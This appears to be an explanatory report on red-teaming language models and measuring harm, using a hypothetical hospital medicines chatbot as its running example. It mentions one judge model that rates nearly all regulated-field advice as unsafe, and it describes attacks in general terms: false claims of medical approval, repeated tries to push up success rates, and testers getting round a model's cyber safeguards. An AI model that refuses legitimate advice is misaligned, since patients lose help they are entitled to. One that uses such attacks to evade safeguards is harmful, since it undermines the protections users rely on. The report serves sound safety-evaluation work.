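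Even so, the choice of instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. If the hospital removed the examples from its instructions between two rounds of testing, and the figures in the table applied, success would fall by about a third, and the hospital might wrongly credit a software fix. It should use the same instructions in both rounds and publish or at least describe them alongside the results.

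### Whom red teamers think they are protecting

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners in China who worked for technology companies, universities and government projects. Few used research on users to decide which harms to look for. One company recruited users, but it chose aggressive ones and trained them as attackers. One red teamer said he tried to take the user's perspective himself.

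Interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. One mentioned people who easily believe others, another mentioned teenagers whose mental state AI might affect, and a third said "only consumers" of her company's shopping platform. Some of this variation is reasonable, since different products have different users. But "teenagers" is too broad to guide a test because it doesn't specify what teenagers ask or how they might misunderstand the reply.

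Companies organised red teaming in ways that made it hard to improve. Most interviewees said that it began after the software had been built, when changes were expensive. One described a boss who hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Some teams worked from lists of banned words, including a government list of 4,000 to 5,000 terms. Testing against such a list could miss a chatbot that gives every patient the wrong dose, because its answers might contain no banned words.

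Alvarado Garcia and colleagues studied a different group, 22 people who had worked with red-teaming datasets (collections of prompts or conversations for testing models). Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Twenty described red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and 19 tested only single exchanges. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. The participants tended to assess risk for people in general rather than for particular groups.

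People who reuse a dataset also take on its creators' choices. One interviewee focused on illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another built a dataset about stigma and kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third found that a popular dataset listed more than 100 harmful actions, many of them the same action reworded. A hospital that bought a ready-made test set could therefore run thousands of prompts, none of them about a missed tablet.

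Neither study can establish how common these habits are. More than half of the practitioners in China had less than a year's experience, and 15 of the 22 people in the other study were PhD students. The researchers who ran the studies work in human-computer interaction, a field that studies users, so they were likely to notice when users were missing. Still, company red teams in China and academics in several other countries had much the same gap, which makes it less likely to be specific to one workplace.

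### Harm without an attacker

Red teaming began as a military exercise in which some participants played the enemy, and cybersecurity specialists later adopted it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that this history encouraged people to think of harm as something hostile actors inflict. That view suits a bank's computer network, where the main worry is a break-in, but a chatbot can also harm a person who only wants good advice.

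Suppose a red teamer pretends to be a patient on a blood thinner and asks about a missed tablet. The chatbot correctly tells her not to double the next dose, so she records the attack as failed and tries a more devious one. She reads fluently, isn't ill, and already knew the answer, so she has no reason to notice that someone else could miss the word "not". More attempts wouldn't help, because each one ends when the answer appears on her screen, before any patient has read it or acted on it.

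Some of the practitioners in China had seen people run into trouble without any attack on the system. One worked on a therapy chatbot. Psychologists had advised on it and their questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI asked the questions. Long questionnaires made some of them anxious or unwilling to continue. A product manager at a company that makes AI for schools said his team called misleading content "not good" rather than "harmful". His team did test for it, but a team that tested only for content it called harmful would not have.

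Ordinary questions can also expose bad answers that attackers have no reason to look for. One interviewee in the dataset study described a model's replies when asked whether using a phone for a long time affects eyesight. The English reply was a harsh warning that it would inevitably ruin the user's vision, while the Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on.

### Widening the exercise

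One reply to this criticism is that red teams can also test ordinary use. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend building scenarios around particular communities and the places where they will use a system, defining harms with specialists, and judging whole conversations rather than single replies. Ren and colleagues want red teaming to start earlier in development, draw on user research, and include members of the public. Outsiders are often freer than employees to speak up about harms.

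Some of this already happens. One participant in the dataset study ran test sessions in Spanish and Basque, and others collected real conversations in which users had tried to get round a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use as well as those its red teamers had written. The hospital could give its red team the stakeholder table and ask patients, carers and an interpreter to contribute questions. These might include half-remembered medicine names, label text typed with mistakes, or an answer that a translation app has garbled.

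There are good reasons to limit how far an exercise is widened. Testing ordinary questions leaves less time for attacks. Ren and colleagues accept that user research would add to the strain on red teamers, many of whom already read disturbing material with little support from their employers. Members of the public who took part would face the same material. The company with the therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test user seemed distressed, and a hospital would need something similar before inviting patients to take part.

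Volunteers can also reveal only so much about misreading. A patient whom the hospital has asked to look for confusing answers will read more carefully than she would at bedtime with a tablet in her hand. She can point out a sentence that might mislead people, but to learn how often it does, the hospital needs to watch people use the answers without telling them which mistake it is looking for. The best use of a wider exercise is to collect more realistic questions and suspicious answers, which the hospital can then test with readers.

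### Rare and severe failures

Another reply is that attackers find failures that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. Suppose one conversation in 10,000, or about four a month, leads the hospital's chatbot to approve a dangerous dose. Staff who read a random sample of 400 conversations would have only a 4% chance of seeing a case. They would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. A red team looking for the failure might find it in an afternoon.

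Before the 2022 exercise, Anthropic's researchers had found in tests with fixed prompts that giving a model sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well made it less toxic. But when people attacked the models in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues found little difference between models with the sample conversations and models without them. They thought the fixed prompts might have been too easy.

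Current models can take far more effort to break. One outside company spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, the testers never got a working attack from that model alone, though in four sessions they produced one with the help of a weaker model. A survey of typical users would very likely have missed this.

This argument justifies keeping the attacks, but a red team may still miss some severe failures. The models in the 2022 exercise were trained on code as well as text, yet none of the recorded attacks involved writing code. Anthropic's staff also found a type of successful attack that was missing from the crowd workers' data. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover.

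### The hospital's brief

The hospital reserves half of its testing time for attacks and divides the rest between ordinary questions and comparisons:

| Part of the brief | What the hospital decides |
|---|---|
| System | The chatbot as patients will see it, in every language it offers |
| Testers | Two experienced red teamers, a pharmacist, a carer, a former patient and an interpreter, with an automated attacker to vary the wording |
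| Attacks | False claims of medical approval, requests for other people's details, and long conversations that put pressure on a warning |
| Ordinary questions | Questions from the logs with names removed, and others that patients and carers suggest |
| Comparisons | The same question in different languages and about patients of different ages |
| Limits | No real patient records, and no testing on the live service |
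| Records | The brief itself, every attempt including the failures, and any correct answer that a tester found hard to follow |

Suppose the team tries 200 times to get the chatbot to approve a double dose, and 12 attempts appear to succeed. This apparent success rate of 6% applies to people who were trying hard to fool the chatbot. If one real conversation in 5,000 contained a similar false claim, and the claims worked equally often, the chatbot would give a dangerous answer about once every two months. If one in 200 did, it would give 12 dangerous answers a month. The red team cannot tell the hospital which rate is closer to the truth, but staff could search the logs for patients who mention a doctor's approval.

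The 12 conversations go to raters, who decide which answers are dangerous. The interpreter has also marked several correct answers as confusing, including the one about not doubling the next dose. An ordinary red-team report would leave these out because the answers are correct, so the brief requires a separate list of them for the people who will run the tests with readers.

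## Deciding whether an output is harmful: criteria and raters

The hospital's red team tried 200 times to get the chatbot to approve a double dose, and 12 attempts appeared to succeed. Someone has to decide which of the answers are harmful, and that decision can change the result as much as repairing the chatbot would.

### The attack success rate

The attack success rate is a fraction:

attack success rate = attempts judged successful ÷ all attempts

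For the hospital, this is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. Anyone can count the attempts, but counting the successes requires a harm criterion. Suppose that in seven of the 12 conversations the chatbot told the patient to take two tablets. In three, it told him to take two only if his pharmacist agreed, and in the last two it explained in general terms why doctors sometimes raise a dose. A criterion that counts every answer except a refusal gives 6%. One that counts any answer mentioning a double dose as an option for this patient gives 5%, and one that counts only direct instructions to take it gives 3.5%. The chatbot's answers are the same in all three cases, so the rate measures harm only relative to the criterion.

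Published papers often give no criterion for harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever an existing program classified as harmful.

A borrowed criterion can make results easier to compare, but it may suit the new task badly. Wan and colleagues ran a toxic-language detector on 1,040 responses to harmful requests. It flagged three responses and missed all 48 that a human annotator considered successful attacks, because harmful instructions are usually polite.

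### Eight evaluators, one set of responses

The 1,040 responses came from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which each received the same 520 harmful requests under the same kind of automated attack. Wan and colleagues had eight evaluators judge every response: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model under attack.

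All eight evaluators agreed on nearly nine in ten responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split over the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human annotator counted as successful, so the high overall agreement is a poor guide to how well they agreed on successful attacks.

Two of the classifiers even pointed to different models as the more vulnerable:

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
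|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 human-labelled successes, and 14 of the misses were misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool assessed each response without the request and flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the difference between the two models found with OpenAI's tool remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The other six evaluators put the models within one percentage point of each other.

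The cutoff also affects the measured success rate. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or more and 1.3% counting only 5s.

The paper's first author assigned all the human labels, after writing the criterion following a trial run and fixing it before labelling the responses. Another annotator might have labelled some responses differently, and the first author could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. The labels therefore can't establish which of the eight evaluators is right, but the evaluators' disagreement with one another does not depend on the labels.

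### Obeying a request and causing harm

Wan and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to two different questions, whether the model did what the request asked and whether its output could cause harm. In their example, a model asked for fake news writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model did not refuse. A human reader may see a joke that could not plausibly hurt anyone.

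Their own criterion combines the two questions. A response about weapons or hacking counts as harmful if it offers steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. Fake news or insults count only if they could cause harm. This is a reasonable compromise, since an annotator cannot safely test bomb instructions, and a model that gives bad ones might give better ones next time. However, the resulting single rate mixes willingness to help with actual danger.

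For a medicines chatbot, the consequence of an output should count for more than whether the chatbot obeyed the request. Patients have good reasons to ask about double doses, and a chatbot that answers by explaining why two tablets would be dangerous has done its job. A refusal can also be harmful if the question is urgent, yet it would count as a success for the safeguards under a criterion based on obedience.

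### When two rates can be compared

Suppose the hospital changes the chatbot's instructions and the attack success rate falls from 6% to 3%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats each rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal under a stated criterion. According to the paper, the drop shows that the chatbot is safer only if the two probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its probability accurately (measurement validity).

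Their analogy for the first condition is a medical trial that compares survival after three years on the old treatment with survival after two years on the new one. Recruiting more patients would not rescue it. Yet Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar comparison in a well-known paper, which reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The rival attack had one response per request. The new one had 392, from which a program picked the most promising. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

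1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to a Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as harmful.

The same arithmetic applies to the hospital. Suppose a false claim of medical approval works 2% of the time and each try is independent. A patient who tries it once has a 2% chance of getting a dangerous answer, an anxious patient who asks six times has an 11% chance, and a red teamer who tries 50 times has a 64% chance. All three figures are correct, but comparing the one-try figure from one month with the 50-try figure from another would mislead the hospital. Changing the red team's instructions between rounds can cause the same problem.

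A measurement can be invalid because the test requests are not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had presented as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Only one was a clear violation, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such requests mostly shows that a model answers ordinary questions.

It can also fail because of errors by the judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether each attempt succeeded. If *a* is the true probability of success, then on average

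attack success rate = (share of harmful outputs flagged × *a*) + (share of harmless outputs flagged × (1 − *a*))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful outputs half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both is expected to flag 46% of the first system's outputs and 60% of the second's. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless outputs from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. The judge misses more harmful outputs from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second.

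As in screening, false alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 3% of the hospital's 200 attempts succeed, and the program judging the answers catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless answers. The expected share of answers flagged is about 7.6%, and roughly ten of the 15 flagged answers are harmless. If an update makes the chatbot's answers longer and the program flags 8% of the harmless ones, the share rises to about 10.5%, although the chatbot is no more dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately on each system and each type of attack.

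They do not apply these demands to red teaming that only looks for examples. One conversation in which the chatbot actually approves a double dose is enough reason to fix the chatbot, however rarely this happens.

### Programs as judges

Automated judges can rate thousands of outputs overnight, but their ratings can be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from models under attack. The judges often did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack that appeared most successful was the least successful after correction for false alarms. That attack tried many variations, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake.

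This result has two limitations. The human labels record whether a model complied, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. The sample also contained only outputs that another program had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals, so the judges would have scored better on an ordinary mix of outputs. But attack success rates depend heavily on these difficult cases, and adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes all agreed on the wrong label.

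Style can also affect automated judges. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, used a model to rewrite 100 answers as lists, news reports and stories. Human labels hardly changed. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, one judge missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones (36%), up from six (12%). Another judge missed no more than before.

Some disagreements are about whether a chatbot should do a task at all. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), one judge model rated most responses in a category covering regulated fields as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. If the hospital used that judge, it might fail nearly every answer, including the correct ones. Before relying on the judge, the hospital should have pharmacists rate a sample of its chatbot's answers, then check whether the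 judge's ratings match theirs.

### Whether people give steady ratings

Human raters can be inconsistent too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

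This figure is based on only three pairs of prompts, which the researchers judged to be equivalent, and it concerns requests rather than model outputs. Inconsistent rating could still have large consequences, because less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found no simple way to identify such raters in advance from their age, politics or other traits.

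The hospital can check for this with little extra work by including some answers twice in different words, such as "take one tablet, not two" and "do not double the dose". If a pharmacist passes one version and fails the other, one may be clearer than the other, or the pharmacist may just be tired. Asking the pharmacist for a reason would help the hospital tell which.

### STAR and matched raters

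Consistent raters may still lack the knowledge to recognise a harm. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming method developed at Google that addresses this by matching raters to the subject. Medical professionals rate conversations about medicine, fact-checkers rate those about public affairs, and members of a demographic group rate attacks aimed at that group.

The method also uses parameterised instructions, which a program writes by filling in a template. Each set of instructions specified a rule for the model to break, how hard to push the model, and a use case, such as searching for information. The red teamer chose the topic. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group by gender, race or both. In January 2024, 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations this way.

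To find out whether matching made a difference, Weidinger and colleagues also had some conversations rated by people outside the targeted group. The table shows how often each set of raters thought the model had definitely or probably broken the rule:

| Rule | Members of the group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. For both rules together, members flagged 45%, while outsiders flagged 39% according to the paper's table and 30% according to its text, so the size of the combined gap is uncertain. Members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive the user had written.

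The template made it possible to compare groups. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which separate tests of race and gender could have missed. Matching the attackers to the group made no significant difference to their success.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared conversations from their exercise and two earlier ones with real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. None of the three exercises fully covered the real problems. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of STAR's conversations. The clusters may partly reflect differences in writing style, but the gap is worrying for a hospital whose chatbot exists to give advice.

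### How much groups disagree

Newer studies suggest that a rater's background matters, though it predicts an individual's ratings poorly. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online tended to give higher ratings, while men and people who were more educated or more liberal tended to give lower ones. These and other traits explained about 2% of the variation, or 7% with combinations of traits included, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm scale.

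Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked at differences between countries. They found only eight safety datasets, from 1,062 candidate records, that included both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped countries by shared values, and in six datasets these groups helped predict ratings even after accounting for the available demographic information. On average, culture and demographics each accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters. Yet roughly 10% of items would probably pass as safe if no raters came from a culture that considered them unsafe.

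A small average effect can hide large disagreements about particular items. One patient who reads poorly also cannot speak for all such patients, so the hospital needs several.

It also matters whose harm raters are asked to judge. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) and *Just a strange pic* (2025), two studies of generated images, asked people separately how harmful an image was to them and how harmful it would be to others. In the second study, raters agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves. A pharmacist can truthfully say that a confusing answer would do her no harm, so the hospital should specify whose harm it means.

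### Votes, groups, experts and arbitrators

Suppose nine people rate the answer about not doubling the next dose. Six read fluently and call it clear, while three read poorly and call it confusing. The hospital could handle the disagreement in several ways:

| Method | Result for this answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | It passes by six votes to three | The result depends on how many of each group the hospital recruited |
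| Separate reporting by group | None of the fluent readers and all of the poor readers object | Small groups give imprecise results |
| Expert review | Pharmacists confirm that the advice is correct | Experts may disagree, or overlook what confuses a patient |
| Arbitration | Another rater reads both sides' reasons and decides | It takes longer, and the result depends on who arbitrates |

A majority vote works well enough when raters make random mistakes about a question with a clear answer, but it works badly here because their disagreement follows a pattern. Reporting each group separately keeps that pattern visible. However, if all three raters in a group object, the true rate of objection could still be anywhere from about 30% to 100%, so the hospital should treat that result as a reason to test more people.

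Experts can disagree badly about medical advice, even though expert review seems the obvious choice for it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model responses about mental health, using the same detailed guide. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one emphasised safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third the person's culture, so averaging their scores could produce a rating that none of them would defend.

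Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is, and raters in another study agreed more. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used criteria written with psychologists and psychiatrists to assess responses to people with symptoms of psychosis. Non-specialist human raters reached substantial agreement using these criteria, and a single automated judge matched their consensus slightly better than a panel of automated judges did. Narrow criteria may be easier to apply consistently than broad ones, although raters can agree on a criterion that leaves out something important.

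In STAR, two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If they differed by two or more points, a third rater arbitrated by reading their reasons and giving another score. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings. Agreement was still moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some raters disagreed because the instructions were unclear, for example about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. In such cases, rewriting the criterion is better than arbitrating each disagreement. Arbitration also doesn't help when both raters overlook the same problem.

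The hospital can combine these methods. Pharmacists should decide whether the advice is clinically safe. Patients and carers should rate how clear it is, with separate results for people who read poorly. An arbitrator can settle large disagreements between pharmacists.

### Rating the 200 attempts

Before anyone rates the answers, the hospital defines an answer as dangerous if a patient who followed it would take the wrong dose or delay urgent care. Two pharmacists then rate all 200 answers without knowing which ones the red team counted as successes. At two minutes each, the 188 answers the red team counted as failures take each pharmacist a little over six hours, but rating them is worth doing because the red team may have missed a dangerous answer.

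Suppose the pharmacists agree that the seven direct instructions to take two tablets are dangerous and the two general explanations are not. They disagree about the three answers that told the patient to ask his pharmacist first. The arbitrator rules that these are not dangerous, since a patient who followed them would ask before taking two tablets. The pharmacists also find one dangerous answer among the other 188, in which the chatbot refused the double dose but told the patient to stop his tablets for a week. In total, 8 of the 200 answers are dangerous, a rate of 4%. The hospital reports this rate with the criterion and mentions the three disputed answers, because some patients would not ask first.

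### Why a rater is not a recipient

Choosing raters from the group concerned works best when the harm is the reader's reaction to the text, because a member who finds a message hateful is reacting much as another member might. But a rater has agreed to read the message, expects something unpleasant and can stop, whereas a recipient may come across it while looking for help.

The difference is greater when harm depends on what the reader does next. Jafari and colleagues point out that clinicians normally draw on a patient's history and body language, but the raters in their study saw only isolated text. The same response might help one person and harm another, and the effects might take months to appear. Even a rater who knows the patient's circumstances has to predict what the patient will do.

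Raters who are looking for faults, such as red-team volunteers, will probably read more carefully than a patient reading at bedtime. People who volunteer to rate text may also be better readers than others in their group.

Misreading creates a more basic problem, because people who misread an answer usually don't know it. If a chatbot tells a patient not to double her next dose and she misses the word "not", she will believe it told her to take two tablets. If she trusts the chatbot, she may rate the answer as clear and helpful. A pharmacist will also approve it, because the advice is correct. Both could therefore give top marks to an answer that leads her to take a double dose.

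## Testing how people understand outputs and act on them

Someone who has misread an answer may still call it clear, so the hospital has to ask readers to do something with it, such as count out the tablets they would take. Researchers have several ways of studying what recipients do, and each covers different links between an output and its consequence:

| Design | What participants do | Links it measures |
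|---|---|---|
| Comprehension test | Read an answer, then explain it or act it out | Interpretation |
| Before-and-after experiment | Make a decision, read an answer, then decide again | Reliance |
| Randomised experiment | Solve a problem with a chatbot or by other means | Interpretation, reliance and intended action together |
| Field test | Use the system for an ordinary purpose, then describe the experience | Exposure, and what users believe and intend |
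| Follow-up after release | Carry on with their lives while researchers collect logs, diaries or medical records | Action and consequence |

### Checking what readers have understood

The easiest method is to ask people whether they find an answer clear, though this records only their impressions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated how clear, trustworthy and easy to act on models' answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit were. Five physicians rated the same answers for accuracy and potential harm, among other things.

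Asking readers to explain an answer in their own words is a better test than asking them to repeat it, and having them act on it is better still. In the study of drug labels, twice as many patients with low literacy could repeat an instruction as could show how many pills to take. A hospital that only asked patients to repeat the chatbot's answer would miss many mistakes.

Small details of the test can change the result. Asking "Would you take one tablet or two?" reveals that the number is important, while saying "Show me what you would take tonight" does not. The chatbot's answer should stay on the screen, because a patient at home can reread it and a test from memory would partly measure recall. The answer should also be as long as the chatbot's real ones, because people miss a "not" more easily in the fourth paragraph than in a single sentence.

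### Recording decisions

Someone may understand an answer and still ignore it, so researchers have to measure reliance separately from understanding. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered clinical questions and stated their confidence, then read a model's analysis and could change their answers and confidence. They explained any change and could highlight the passages that had influenced them.

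This design can detect too much reliance as well as too little. People have relied on the model too much if they switch from a right answer to a wrong one after reading a faulty analysis, and too little if they keep a wrong answer after reading a correct analysis. One weakness is that few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, and doing so may make them less willing to change it.

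*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested how warnings about risk affect trust. Participants read prepared conversations about problems such as diabetes and loneliness, then reported how much they trusted language models and how confident they felt about when to rely on them. Using prepared conversations prevents some participants from getting better answers by luck, but it cannot reveal failures that begin with the user's own question. Reported trust is also a poor substitute for observing how people rely on the models.

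### The public and medical chatbots

Bean and colleagues let people ask their own questions. People using chatbots named relevant conditions far less often than the models did alone. To test whether participants would have done better without a chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

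Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they based that choice on. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and about 43% of all responses were right. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, so even a participant who always followed the chatbot's advice would often have been wrong.

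In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and participants supplied more later in only seven of those. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person got advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

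Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Yet people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes. A hospital that judged its chatbot by a satisfaction survey could likewise overestimate how much it helps users.

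The experiment was limited by its participants, who were not ill or frightened. They were also all English-speaking adults, which leaves out some of the people a hospital should worry about most. Data collection ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024, so all three models are now old.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Most later tests have not included members of the public. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* gave 45 written cases to 16 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model chose the right level of care 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

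The form of a test affects the result even when no human users take part. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, instead of a visit to an emergency department, for more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated that evaluation with five models, using structured questions and messages worded as a patient might write them. As its title states, part of the measured failure came from the format.

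Some newer experiments do include people. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes one in which 101 physicians worked through cases with and without GPT-5.4 in April 2026, but physicians know which symptoms to mention and can spot a bad suggestion. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2026) describes the closest match to the study by Bean and colleagues, a trial with 6,360 participants that compared DeepSeek with ordinary internet search and finished in July 2025. The trial's results would help show whether the British findings apply elsewhere.

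The size of the gap is therefore uncertain for current models. Their scores when working alone are a poor guide to it, because the 2024 models also scored well alone.

### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow, so researchers may want to have a language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same ten scenarios. They told GPT-4o that it was a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three chatbots ten times.

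| | People with a chatbot | Simulated patients with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | Fewer than 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right course of action | Fewer than 44.2% | 57.3% |

The simulated patients were also far too consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right action either every time or never. Their results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would struggle to choose an action, and did not predict those in which people would struggle to identify conditions. So an assessor could not correct the simulation by subtracting a fixed amount from its scores.

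One likely reason is that the simulated patient had the full scenario in front of it and could describe the symptoms in order. Newer models may imitate people better, but the hospital would have another problem simulating patients who read poorly. If it told a model to miss the word "not" in 10% of answers, the model might do so at about that rate, and the hospital still wouldn't know how often its patients miss the word.

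Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults before anyone recruits volunteers. They can reveal, for example, that a chatbot never asks about other medicines or that it gives contradictory advice in long conversations.

### The same answer for different people

Participants in the British study played characters, so the study could not show how one answer would affect people in very different circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined this question using an AI judge instead of human readers. They wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

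The judge rated the answers for a generic user, then rated them again for particular users whose profiles it could read. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which covered 14 factors such as age, income, debt, health and family. Highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support.

| Subject and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
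|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

For highly vulnerable users, the scores fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). One profile describes a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. A model answers a general question about losing weight without a gym by recommending a calorie deficit, weigh-ins once or twice a week, and waist measurements. This is ordinary advice for many adults, but it could trigger a relapse in her. The answer suggests that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional, but only at the end.

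Real users often mention their circumstances, which might let a model adjust its advice. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question, chosen using two rankings. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the 14 factors by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 factors for health and 3.75 for finance, and the choice of list made no significant difference.

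When the question included five facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4. The gap between the ratings with and without a profile shrank, but for highly vulnerable users it still ranged from 0.71 points for Gemini's financial advice to 1.44 for Claude's health advice.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. The judge's instructions let it score an answer one point lower for a highly vulnerable user, and one point higher for a user with low vulnerability, than the other scoring rules implied. This could account for part of the two-point drop and much of the gap that remained after disclosure. Kempermann and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and did not check the judge against human experts, but the example of the girl with anorexia is persuasive even without the scores.

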